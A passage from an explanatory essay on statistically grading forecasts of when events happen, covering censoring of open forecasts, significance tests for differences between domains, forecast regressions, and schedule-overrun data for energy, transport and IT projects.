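Forecasts that are not due yet can go into a survival analysis, because it measures each wait from the day the forecaster made the prediction. Including only the ones that have already come true is a mistake, because those events all happened early. For example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions on 1 January 2018 with dates running to 2050, and promised to review them every January. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) is his fifth review. An event predicted for 2040 could have come true by that review only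 if it happened about 17 years early.

Probability forecasts have the same problem, as Lehmann (2025) demonstrates with simulations and real data in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. Suppose someone correctly gives each of 100 events a 10% chance of happening within ten years. After five years, perhaps five have happened, and it is too soon to mark any of the others as failures. A grader who counts only settled questions would find that events forecast at 10% happened 100% of the time.

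Lehmann looked at 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, of which only 35 had closing dates in the future. Including those 35 raised the rate at which events happened, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann recommends dropping all questions whose closing date has not passed, even if they already have an answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar rule for testing AI systems on past questions. It reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had resolved early, so a system that knew the date of the test could work out their answers without forecasting.

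This rule is enough for yes-or-no questions, which all have an answer by their closing date. But a forecast of when something will happen can still be open long after the predicted date, and an overdue forecast has to stay in the record as a censored observation.

### Events that may never happen

If an event never happens, its ratio is infinite, and one such event makes the geometric mean infinite too. The median is still finite if more than half of the events happen. Another approach is to estimate the share of events that never happen and, separately, the typical ratio among the rest. Medical statisticians call this a cure model because, in medicine, the first number is the share of patients whose disease will not return.

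The "never" share comes from the level at which the Kaplan-Meier curve stops falling. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* cautions that this works only if the follow-up is long enough. In the six-event example, the last two events happen in years 12 and 20, so a grader who sees the curve at 33% in year 8 might wrongly conclude that a third of the events will never happen.

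Statistical tests don't reliably prevent this mistake. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 cases in which the event would eventually happen to every case, but its chance rose and fell over time. After two to three units of follow-up, the curves levelled off with 55 to 60% of cases still waiting, and standard tests indicated that the plateau was real and the follow-up sufficient. With follow-up extended to between six and seven units, the plateau dropped to about 25%, and the tests indicated the same thing. The curves had levelled off because both follow-up periods ended when the chance of the event was low.

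A technology that advances only when it is funded could produce the same pattern. It is safer to report the share of events that had not happened within a stated multiple of the predicted lead. In the example, a third of the events had not happened after twice the predicted lead.

### Abandoned and reworded goals

Sometimes there is a clear reason an event will not happen, such as a company cancelling the project. Putter and Andersen recommend treating these cases as competing risks, which means recording them as outcomes separate from the event itself.

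Suppose one of the two open events in the example is a product launch that the company cancels in year 5. If the grader treats it as an ordinary censored forecast, the calculation is the same as for the forecast made three years late. The estimated chance of an event happening within 8 years is 78%, but only four of the six events, or 67%, happened. The 78% is an estimate of what would have happened without cancellations, and it is right only if the cancelled project had the same prospects as the others. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that nobody can test this kind of assumption. Companies are probably more likely to cancel projects that are going badly, so censoring them will tend to overstate how often a forecaster's predictions come true on time. It is clearer to report that four events happened, one was cancelled and one is still open.

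A forecaster may also change a goal before meeting it. Suppose a company says it will sell a robot that does laundry unaided within two years. After three years it sells one that needs a remote operator, and after five it sells one that works alone. The ratio is 2.5 under the original wording and 1.5 if the grader accepts the first robot. The original goal should stay open until something meets it, and any revised goal should count as a new forecast with its own start date. Otherwise, a company could improve its record by lowering its goals. If the wording was vague from the start, as with Simon's forecast about music, the grader can calculate the results under both readings.

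### When one domain has more open forecasts

Suppose a forecaster makes six forecasts about rockets and six about software, each predicting an event in 4 years. In both domains the events take 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 years. The only difference is that the rocket forecasts are 20 years old and the software forecasts are 8 years old. Counting only the events that have happened gives a ratio of 1.80 for rockets and 1.22 for software. This gap comes entirely from the age of the forecasts, so it does not justify a separate multiplier for each domain.

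*Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same effect in epidemics. Completed hospital stays are shorter than average, and the bias is worse when cases are growing quickly, because more of the patients are recent. Similarly, forecasters will tend to look more punctual in a young field where most of their forecasts are new.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate gives a median of 6 years for both domains. A grader could also ignore events that happened more than 8 years after they were forecast, so that forecasts in both domains have had the same time to come true. Either way, the grader should report the number of open forecasts in each domain next to the ratio.

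### Lists of missed deadlines

Critics often make the opposite selection and collect only the deadlines that forecasters missed. This can make an unbiased forecaster seem to predict events too early. Forecaster B's events, in the first section, came early as often as late. But B's two missed deadlines alone have a geometric mean ratio of 1.49, almost the same as the 1.5 for Forecaster A, whose events always came late.

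Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* is an online timeline of 29 claims made between 1950 and 2025. Each claim had to be falsifiable, come from a different notable, named person, and have a deadline that passed unmet by 28 August 2026. All 29 therefore failed, and the headline figure of "12 of 29 named forecasters" who set deadlines in the last ten years that passed unmet counts only the people whose claims date from 2016 to 2025. It is easy to misread as a failure rate of 41%.

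The list shows that, for decades, well-known people have given dates for AI that were too early. It can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out every forecast that came true. It also can't show that AI forecasts are usually too early, because someone who predicts an event for 2040 and sees it happen in 2026 has made a large error without missing a deadline. The list does include a few claims that were too pessimistic, such as Brooks's prediction that the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020.

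The list of deadlines is also a poor basis for comparing domains. Self-driving cars are the largest recent cluster, but that may be because car executives announce more dates than other people. The list can't provide a multiplier either, because it doesn't include the dates when the events happened, if they have happened at all.

The counting rule also affects whose errors stand out. A second version by Keenable counts every statement separately and has 44 misses by 30 people. Six are by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who could appear only once under the other rule. Some entries were not plain forecasts. Keenable notes that Mark Zuckerberg's was a goal and that the entry by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was a most likely date. An event can easily happen after its most likely date without the forecaster having made a mistake.

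To estimate how often AI deadlines are missed, a researcher would need to choose forecasts without regard to how they turned out, such as every dated claim in a set of interviews, and then follow all of them. *How We're Predicting AI*, by Armstrong and Sotala, uses a database of 95 predictions of when AI would be created. Such a database is a better starting point than a list of missed deadlines, but it can include only predictions that somebody recorded, and people may be more likely to remember the ones that turned out strikingly right or wrong.

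## How can a real difference between domains be told from chance?

Suppose someone has made eight forecasts about rockets and eight about software, and all sixteen events have happened. The average log ratio is 0.9 for rockets and 0.4 for software, so rocket events typically took 2.5 times as long as predicted and software events 1.5 times as long. This difference alone doesn't justify giving each domain its own multiplier, because any two groups of eight forecasts will have somewhat different averages, even if the forecaster is equally good at both subjects.

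Statisticians start from the null hypothesis that the errors in every domain come from the same distribution. They then estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap between domains at least as large as the one in the record.

### A test for two domains

The answer depends on how much the errors scatter. Suppose the log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each domain, so that about two-thirds of events fall within a factor of 2.2 of the domain's typical ratio. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap produced by luck, is then

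0.8 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.4

The observed gap is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Dividing it by the standard error gives a t statistic of 1.25. If the null hypothesis is true, a gap at least this large in either direction occurs by chance about 23% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. With sixteen forecasts, significance requires a t of about 2.14.

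| | Typical ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 2.5 | 1.3 to 4.8 |
| Software | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| All sixteen forecasts | 1.9 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Rocket ratio divided by software ratio | 1.6 | 0.7 to 3.9 |

The case for separate multipliers depends on the last row. The rocket ratio could be lower than the software ratio or nearly four times as high. The record is too small to show whether the two domains differ.

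In the first two rows, the rocket interval lies entirely above 1, so the forecaster's rocket dates were significantly too early, while the software interval includes 1, so the software dates were not significantly too early. These two results don't establish that the forecaster has a problem with rockets but not with software. That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the two domains, and the difference has a t of only 1.25.

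The third row shows that the same sixteen forecasts are fairly good evidence that this person is usually late. Showing that someone is later in one domain than in another takes much more data, because the grader has to compare two uncertain averages, each based on half the forecasts.

### How many forecasts are enough

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. The number of forecasts needed in each domain is roughly

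2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / true gap)²

In a large sample, a gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of records to reach significance. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and a true gap of 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 2.56, or about 40 resolved forecasts in each domain. Unresolved forecasts carry less information, so a record with many of them needs to be larger.

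With eight forecasts per domain, the test has only about 20% power, so a grader would miss the real difference about four times out of five.

Smaller differences take many more forecasts to detect. If one domain's typical ratio is twice the other's, 21 forecasts per domain are enough. If it is 1.5 times the other's, the grader needs 61 per domain, and if it is 1.25 times, about 200. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number needed to a quarter. Simon's four forecasts from 1957 are far fewer than any of these numbers.

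Testing a small record also exaggerates the differences it detects. With eight forecasts per domain and the same scatter, a gap is significant only if one domain's ratio is at least 2.4 times the other's. If the true figure is 1.65, every significant result will be an overestimate, and a multiplier based on it will be too large.

### The permutation test

The t-test is exact only if the errors in both domains follow bell curves with the same spread. It usually works in large samples even when they don't, as *Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) explains, because averages of many observations approximately follow a bell curve. Eight forecasts are a small sample, and one project that takes ten times as long as forecast can distort both the average and the standard deviation.

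A permutation test doesn't require bell curves. It relies on the fact that if the domain makes no difference, the labels "rockets" and "software" are arbitrary, and the grader could have attached them to the forecasts in any other way. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the gap between the two domains' average log ratios.
2. Put all the log ratios together and divide them again into two groups of the original sizes, ignoring the real labels.
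3. Calculate the gap for this new division, and repeat for every possible division.
4. Find the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

The events of Forecasters A and B from the first section make a small example, if we treat them as one person's forecasts in two domains. The geometric means of the ratios are 1.50 and 0.84, which looks like a big difference. There are 70 ways to divide eight forecasts into two groups of four. In 14 of them the gap is at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 14/70, or 20%. (A t-test gives about 16%.)

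Very small records can't produce a significant result. Six forecasts can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every rocket forecast missed by more than every software forecast, the two-sided p-value would be 10%. Sixteen forecasts can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways. For larger records, a computer can use a random sample of the possible splits, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the test remains valid.

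The permutation test's false alarm rate is exactly right if the two domains have identical error distributions. But if they have the same typical ratio and different amounts of scatter, the shuffled data no longer resemble the real data. If the groups also differ in size, the test can raise far too many false alarms (Chung and Romano, 2013, *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*). Suppose a record has 40 rocket forecasts and eight software forecasts with the same average log ratio, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for rockets and 0.8 for software. Chung and Romano's large-sample formulas imply that a test at the 5% level would find a difference about 20% of the time.

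They divide the gap by its standard error, recalculated for each division of the data, and compare these t-like statistics instead of the raw gaps. The test is then still exact when the distributions are identical, and approximately right in large samples when only the averages are equal. The correction matters even more for medians, because without it a permutation test can give wrong results even when the groups are of equal size.

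A difference in scatter can help a planner decide how much margin to leave, but it is no reason to use a different multiplier.

### When lead time looks like a domain effect

A significant result makes luck an unlikely explanation for a difference between domains, but it does not show that the domain caused the difference. A fixed delay gives short forecasts higher ratios, as in the earlier example of rocket launches and new drugs. If every event is one year late, one-year forecasts have a ratio of 2 and five-year forecasts have a ratio of 1.2. With enough forecasts, that difference will be significant whatever the forecasts are about.

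The domain equation from the previous section can separate the two explanations if it also has a coefficient for the predicted lead. With no open forecasts, it is an ordinary regression:

ln(actual lead) = *a* + *b* × ln(predicted lead) + *c* × (1 for software, 0 for rockets) + scatter

Here *b* is that coefficient, or slope, and the domain term *c* is the difference between rocket and software forecasts of the same length.

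Here is a case where the answer is known in advance, because every event is one year late.

| | Predicted leads (years) | Ratios | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 1.2 | 1.76 |
| Software | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.36 |

Comparing the averages suggests that the forecaster is worse at predicting rocket timelines, but the regression gives a slope of 0.68 and a domain term of exactly zero.

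This works only because each domain has forecasts of both lengths. If every rocket forecast were for one year and every software forecast for five, no calculation could separate the effect of domain from the effect of length. The grader would have to find longer rocket forecasts or give up the comparison.

A constant multiplier makes sense only if the slope is 1. Otherwise, the right multiplier changes with the length of the forecast. In the example, it is 2 for a one-year forecast and 1.2 for a five-year forecast. Extending the line beyond the data is also risky. At ten years, the line gives a multiplier of 0.96, which would move the forecast date slightly earlier even though the event will be a year late.

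### Mincer and Zarnowitz's test

Economists have tested forecasts with this kind of regression since at least 1969, when Mincer and Zarnowitz's *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* plotted actual values against predicted ones and fitted a straight line. For a forecaster with no correctable error, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and the paper tests both conditions together. If the slope is 1 but the intercept is not 0, the forecaster misses by the same amount everywhere. If the slope is not 1, the error depends on the size of the forecast. With lead times on a log scale, a constant amount becomes a constant factor, so a multiplier can fix the first kind of error but not the second.

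They also split a forecaster's average squared error into three parts. Shifting every forecast by the same amount would remove the first part, and also correcting the slope would remove the second. The third is scatter that neither correction can remove. The table gives the split for one set of business forecasts of the US economy made between 1953 and 1963.

| Variable | Same shift for all | Slope | Scatter |
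|---|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 39% | 5% | 55% |
| Consumer spending | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Spending on plant and equipment | 4% | 44% | 52% |
| Industrial production | 2% | 3% | 95% |

The same forecasters seem to need a different correction for each subject. Adding a constant would have fixed most of the error in their consumer spending forecasts, but almost none of the error in their industrial production forecasts. These figures overstate how well the corrections work, because Mincer and Zarnowitz calculated them from the forecasts they were correcting. Each row also uses only ten or eleven annual forecasts. At the looser 10% level, they rejected an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the values for perfect forecasts, for the first three variables but not for industrial production. As with the rockets and software, they didn't test whether the variables differed from each other.

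*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applies the same test to a much larger collection of quarterly surveys that began in 1968. The inflation forecasts tended to be too low and did very poorly on the test, while forecasts of several other variables generally did much better.

Mincer and Zarnowitz put the forecast on the right-hand side of the equation because it is what people have when they need to make a correction. Using the actual outcome instead can reverse the result. *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?* (Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, 2012) compares studies of whether big projects overrun by a larger percentage than small ones. Studies that measured size by actual cost found that they do, while those that used estimated cost found no relationship or the opposite one. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the first finding is partly an artefact.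 A project that happens to go badly has both a higher actual cost and a larger overrun, so the two rise together even if size has no effect.

Measuring size by the forecaster's estimate creates a milder distortion in the other direction. Some predicted waits are long because the forecaster guessed high by chance, and those events tend to happen before their predicted dates. Suppose the true typical waits have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and the forecaster's guesses add random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A regression of log actual waits on log predicted waits will then have a slope of 0.8, even if long tasks are no easier to predict than short ones. That slope is still the right one for correcting the next forecast, but it isn't evidence about why long forecasts miss by less.

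### Difficulty, wording and date

Other differences between forecasts can look like a domain effect in the same way, and the grader can control for each one by adding a term to the regression.

Vague wording usually makes a forecaster look more punctual, because the grader can accept an early, partial success. If the software forecasts are vaguer than the rocket forecasts, they will therefore seem more punctual. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, rated how much interpretation each of 435 forecasts needed on a five-point scale, and about 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. One forecast from 1964 predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for individual soldiers, but the bazooka already fit that description in 1942. Presumably the forecasters meant something else, but nobody can say when it arrived. A grader with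 ratings like these can include them in the regression, or check whether the gap between domains remains among the clearly worded forecasts.

The year of the forecast matters because shocks hit many projects at once. If most of the rocket forecasts date from just before a recession and most of the software forecasts from just after it, the rockets will look worse. Including a term for the year or period makes it possible to compare forecasts made under similar conditions. As with lead time, this works only if the domains overlap in date. If someone forecast only rockets in the 1990s and only software since, the effect of the domain can't be separated from the effect of the date.

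Difficulty is the hardest to handle because nobody can measure it directly. *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* lists several things besides skill that affect an observed error, including uncertainty that no estimator could remove, selection bias and mistakes in recording the actual cost. A person could be equally skilled in two fields and still miss by more in the less predictable one. Comparing several forecasters on the same events partly solves this. If they all ran late on software by about the same factor, the cause is probably the subject or a shared assumption rather than one person's judgment.

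Judging the forecaster's skill requires adjusting for difficulty, but correcting the next software forecast doesn't, as long as the next project is about as hard as the earlier ones. The correction works whether the past delays came from poor judgment or from software being hard.

Each added term also leaves less data for estimating the others. A regression with terms for lead time, domain, vagueness, year and difficulty has six numbers to estimate, including the intercept. With only sixteen forecasts, none of those estimates will be precise.

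### Forty statements about eight events

All of these calculations assume that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts in public records rarely are. A chief executive may predict the same product launch in five interviews, and if the launch slips, all five predictions will be too early.

Suppose a domain has 40 statements in groups of five, with each group about a single event, and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.6. The equivalent number of independent forecasts is

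40 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) = 40 / 3.4 ≈ 12

If the statements in each group always missed by exactly the same factor, the 40 would be worth only 8, one for each event.

Clustering can change the result of a test. With 40 independent forecasts in each domain, the gap of 0.5 from the rocket and software example has a t of 2.8 and is clearly significant. With 40 clustered statements in each, the t is about 1.5, and the gap is no longer significant. To restore 80% power, the grader would need 136 statements per domain, from about 27 or 28 events.

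A simple solution is to average the log ratios for each event and test the averages. Another is to run the permutation test on whole events, so that all five statements about a launch stay together in each shuffle. If some events' errors scatter more than others', the test needs an adjustment, and *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) derives one for small numbers of groups. Statements can also cluster by author, source document or year, and the grader has to decide which kind of cluster is most likely to contain statements with similar errors.

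When the dependence is more complicated, the grader can simulate it. Farmer and Lafond tested whether forecast errors for 53 technologies came from one common distribution, after allowing for the length of the forecast and how much each technology's cost normally fluctuates. For each year in the data, they forecast later costs using only the preceding years, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Many of these overlapped, so treating them as independent would have made the evidence look far stronger than it was. They therefore used their model to generate 10,000 artificial copies of the dataset with the same overlaps, and checked whether the real errors were unusual by comparison.

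They did not, for the best-fitting version of the model. This test was fairly easy to pass, because Farmer and Lafond had set one of the model's parameters to match the size of the errors. But the result shows that forecast errors can differ a lot in size between technologies without needing separate explanations. The price of American milk typically fluctuated by about 2% a year and the price of transistors by 24%, and forecast errors were correspondingly larger for transistors.

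### Many domains at once

Ten domains make 45 pairs. If the null hypothesis is true and the grader tests each pair at the 5% level, about two pairs will differ significantly by chance (45 × 0.05 = 2.25). The chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 45 pairs would need a p-value below 0.0011. This guards against false positives, but detecting the gap of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 86 forecasts per domain instead of 40. A first step that needs less data is a single test of whether the ten domains differ at all. Partial pooling, which estimates all the domains together, also avoids picking out the most extreme pair.

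Mullins tested for differences between domains using real forecasts from 16 documents, all with horizons of at least ten years. A forecast counted as successful if the event fell within the 30% margin described earlier for hit rates, or within the range of dates when the forecast gave one.

| Domain | Forecasts | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
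| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

The counts only partly support Mullins's conclusion that forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Fisher's exact test, which works like a permutation test for successes and failures, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.11 for the economy against energy and 0.20 for the economy against the environment. Six domains make 15 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0033. The gap between the economy and demographics meets this threshold, at 0.0001, but the gap between the economy and natural resources, at 0.02, does not. Mullins mentions the correction but applies it as if there were only two tests.

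A single test of all six domains gives a p-value of about 1.5%, which would be reasonable evidence of a difference if the 435 forecasts were independent. They probably weren't, because each document supplied an average of about eleven forecasts in each domain it covered, and success rates for whole documents ranged from 0 to 100%. If forecasts from the same document and domain had a correlation of just 0.1, the 435 forecasts would provide about as much information as half that number of independent ones, and the p-value would rise to roughly 20%.

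Mullins suggests that the forecasting method may partly explain why economic forecasts did poorly, since 53% of them came from games and scenarios, a relatively unsuccessful method. The effect looks small, because about 35% of the economic forecasts would have been right if they had succeeded at the average rate for their methods. That is close to the average for the whole record and nearly twice the actual figure.

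Even if the economy really is harder to forecast, a hit rate isn't enough to calculate a correction multiplier. Mullins also found that misses across the whole record were about equally likely to be early or late.

### Redrawing the domains

A grader can report far fewer tests than they could have run. For example, a forecaster whose errors are unrelated to subject might have a record of sixteen forecasts, two on each of eight topics, with log ratios that again have a standard deviation of 0.8. A critic looks at the errors, puts the four topics with the latest results into one domain and the other four into another, and names each domain. On average, one domain's typical ratio will be about 2.3 times the other's. The difference will be significant on an ordinary t-test more often than not, even though it arose by chance.

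Even an honest grader can create a false difference between domains by deciding where borderline forecasts belong after seeing their errors. A forecast about the software that lands a rocket, for example, could count as rockets or as software. Five such forecasts can be sorted in 32 ways, and it is natural to prefer the one that makes the pattern clearest. The simplest protection is to fix the domains before seeing any errors, which is one purpose of preregistration. If it is too late for that, the grader can repeat the search on shuffled data, choosing the most favourable boundary each time, and see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one.

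Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. The forecasts fell into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, and less than half were correct in every other field. If each field had about eleven forecasts and a true success rate of 45%, a given field would have a 1.5% chance of getting nine or more right, but the chance that at least one of the nine fields would do so is about 12%.

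*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), whose hit rates appeared earlier, found a similar pattern. It tested nine attributes of forecasts, including technology area, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Only forecasting method and time horizon had a significant effect. Even so, forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, which Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data. With many areas compared, these could easily have come out ahead by luck. Albright's result makes luck a less likely explanation if the two studies graded different forecasts, because a chance pattern in one set of forecasts is unlikely to recur in another.

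## Do projects and technologies in different fields run late by different amounts?

On average, nuclear power stations take about 65% longer to build than planned, while solar farms finish roughly on time. These figures come from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam. Flyvbjerg has published data on large projects since at least 2002, and many claims about which kinds of project run late rely on it.

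The report compares each project's actual duration with the one its planners estimated when the owner decided to build, so an average schedule overrun of 65% means an average R of 1.65. (By coincidence, that is almost the same factor as for the honours theses in the first section.)

| Project type | Projects | Average schedule overrun | Share that finished late | Schedule significantly different from dams? | Average cost overrun |
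|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 65% | 93% | Yes | 122% |
| Rail | 308 | 48% | 80% | No | 41% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 80% | – | 96% |
| Coal, oil, gas and diesel power | 124 | 36% | 76% | No | 31% |
| Bridges | 51 | 23% | 74% | No | 32% |
| Tunnels | 56 | 22% | 50% | Yes | 38% |
| Wind power | 53 | 22% | 64% | Yes | 13% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% | Yes | 24% |
| Power transmission | 50 | 8% | 12% | Yes | 8% |
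| Solar power | 39 | 0% | 22% | Yes | 1% |

Because the inquiry was about a dam, Flyvbjerg and Budzier tested each project type against dams and reported no tests of other pairs. They used the Wilcoxon test, which compares the order of the overruns and not their averages, so a single extreme overrun can't determine the result. Nuclear power, roads, transmission and solar differed from dams with p-values below 0.001, and these differences remain significant after a correction for nine tests. The difference for wind, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, does not. Tunnels differ significantly from dams and bridges don't, but this doesn't show that tunnels differ from bridges, and the average overruns of the two are almost identical.

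The project counts include projects with no schedule data. Of the 274 dams, 249 have schedules, but probably only a small fraction of the road projects do. Elsewhere in the report, the average schedule overrun for all transport projects outside Canada is 42%. Roads, bridges and tunnels each average a little over 20% and rail averages 48%, so the overall average can be 42% only if rail supplies nearly four-fifths of the schedules. There are only 308 rail projects, so unless one of the published averages is wrong, the average for roads must come from fewer than 100 of the 963 road projects.

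The averages also overstate how late a typical project is. The median dam was 27% late, but the average was 42% because a few dams took several times as long as planned. A multiplier of 1.42 would be too large for more than half of the dams.

### Differences within a type

Average delays differ about as much between dams in different places as between different types of project. Canadian dams ran 13% late on average and dams elsewhere 43%, a significant difference even though there were only 19 Canadian dams. *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 large dams, not all of them hydroelectric, built between 1934 and 2007. Their average schedule overrun was 27% in North America and 83% in South Asia, a wider gap than the one between wind farms and nuclear plants. South Asian dams ran significantly later than those in the rest of the world (p = 0.01).

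Regional differences make it harder to choose a reference class. Someone planning a dam in India could use the record for all dams or the record for South Asian dams, and the two give quite different corrections. The regional gap in delays may also be due to something other than region. Ansar and colleagues found an even larger gap in cost, with average overruns of 11% in North America and 104% elsewhere, but the regional differences were no longer significant after controlling for project scale and other factors.

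The dams' construction dates seem to matter less and probably don't affect the averages much, since neither study found any improvement in dam schedules over time. Renewable power may be different, as Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, cite a study of more than ten thousand renewable projects that found delays getting worse this century.

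Greig and colleagues also collected schedules for 401 clean energy and industrial projects completed between 1980 and 2023. The average R was 1.51, or 1.39 without the 181 nuclear projects, which implies an average of about 1.66 for nuclear. This is close to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 1.65, but it is weak confirmation because Budzier co-wrote both studies and their full datasets, which include 192 and 191 nuclear projects, probably cover mostly the same plants.

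Solar again had the best schedule record. Hydrogen production by electrolysis had the worst, but that ranking is based on seven projects. Greig and colleagues tested whether overruns were greater than zero, not whether one technology ran later than another, and they advise caution because the number of projects varies so much between technologies. They attribute solar's record to standard designs and modular equipment, which make building a solar farm more like manufacturing. In a Boston University article about another study, of 662 energy projects, the researcher Sovacool likewise says that wind and solar are less likely to be delayed.

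The table doesn't include information technology. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that public-sector IT projects took 24% longer than initially expected on average, which would put them near roads and wind farms and well below dams and rail. But a minority of IT projects do much worse than the average. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), one in six of 1,471 projects was an extreme case, with average overruns of almost 70% in schedule and 200% in cost.

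### Cost overruns are a poor guide to delays

Most research on project overruns is about money, but people often quote it as if it were about time. Projects with larger cost overruns don't necessarily have longer delays. In the table, dams overran their budgets by more than twice as much as rail projects, but rail projects ran slightly later. Tunnels had much larger cost overruns than wind farms but the same average delay.

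Cost and schedule overruns don't match closely in individual projects either. Among the dams Ansar and colleagues studied, the correlation between the two was only 0.17. Flyvbjerg and Budzier classed 10% of the dams they studied as extreme on cost and 6% as extreme on schedule, but only 2% as both.

Cost overruns also have more extreme outliers, which makes their averages less reliable. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 types of project by α, a measure of how quickly very large overruns become rare. Projects that exceed their budget by ten times as much are a hundred times rarer if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1. At 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of a real sample keeps jumping as new extreme overruns are added. IT was the only type with an α that low. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) also found this kind of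 distribution, known as a power law, and recommends looking beyond the mean and standard deviation.

The average cost overrun of 27% for the 1,471 IT projects is therefore not a reliable estimate of the average in the next sample. Delays seem to be more predictable, at least for dams, where Ansar and colleagues found that schedule overruns also had a long tail of bad cases, but a thinner one than cost overruns.

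Researchers have tested differences between project types more directly for cost than for time. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports a significant difference in cost overrun among three types of transport project, in a sample of 258. The test compares all three types at once, and a comparison of ten project types would need the same kind of test. But for the reasons above, it can't show whether the three types also differ in how late they run.

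### The dispute over baselines and samples

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked this whole line of research, using terms such as "fake news" and "myths". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) quote their objections and reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The argument is about cost, but much of it applies to time.

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Flyvbjerg's studies use the estimate at the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that this can inflate overruns, and preferred the budget when the contract is signed, which comes later and is usually closer to the final cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the right baseline depends on the question. They said the contract budget is suitable for judging contractors, but judging whether a government was well informed when it approved a project requires the estimate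 it had at the time. They added that the real commitment often comes long before the formal decision, and that measuring from that point would make overruns even larger.

It seems right for a forecaster to apply a correction learned from estimates made at one stage to new estimates made at the same stage. But a later baseline doesn't always reduce the schedule overrun, because the lead time shrinks as well. Suppose a government approves a railway that should take 6 years, signs the contract two years later, and finishes the railway 9 years after approval.

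| Baseline | Predicted lead (years) | Actual lead (years) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Contract, completion date unchanged | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Contract, completion date moved back a year | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

Using the same baseline for every type of project doesn't fully solve the problem. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that no international standard says how detailed an estimate must be when a project is approved. If owners usually approve solar farms after choosing the panels and the site, but approve nuclear plants with much of the design unfinished, then the table compares estimates made late in planning with estimates made early. That would be a real difference between the industries, but it wouldn't mean nuclear engineers are worse at predicting dates from the same amount of information.

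Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's other main objection was that the original sample of 258 transport projects did not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had acknowledged this in 2002. They include every project with reliable data, and argue that this makes overruns look smaller than they are, because managers with bad records have reasons to keep their data private. They also reply that a sample is large enough if its results are statistically significant, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a biased sample can also give highly significant results.

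Sampling can change how large overruns appear. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited a report from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced costs. The institute had no data on early costs for 68% of the projects and assumed that these had no early overruns. In the 51 projects for which it collected data by hand, 65% overran and the average overrun was 52%. Flyvbjerg's figures were 86% and 28%. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cited a study of Florida highways that included only projects that had overrun on cost and time.

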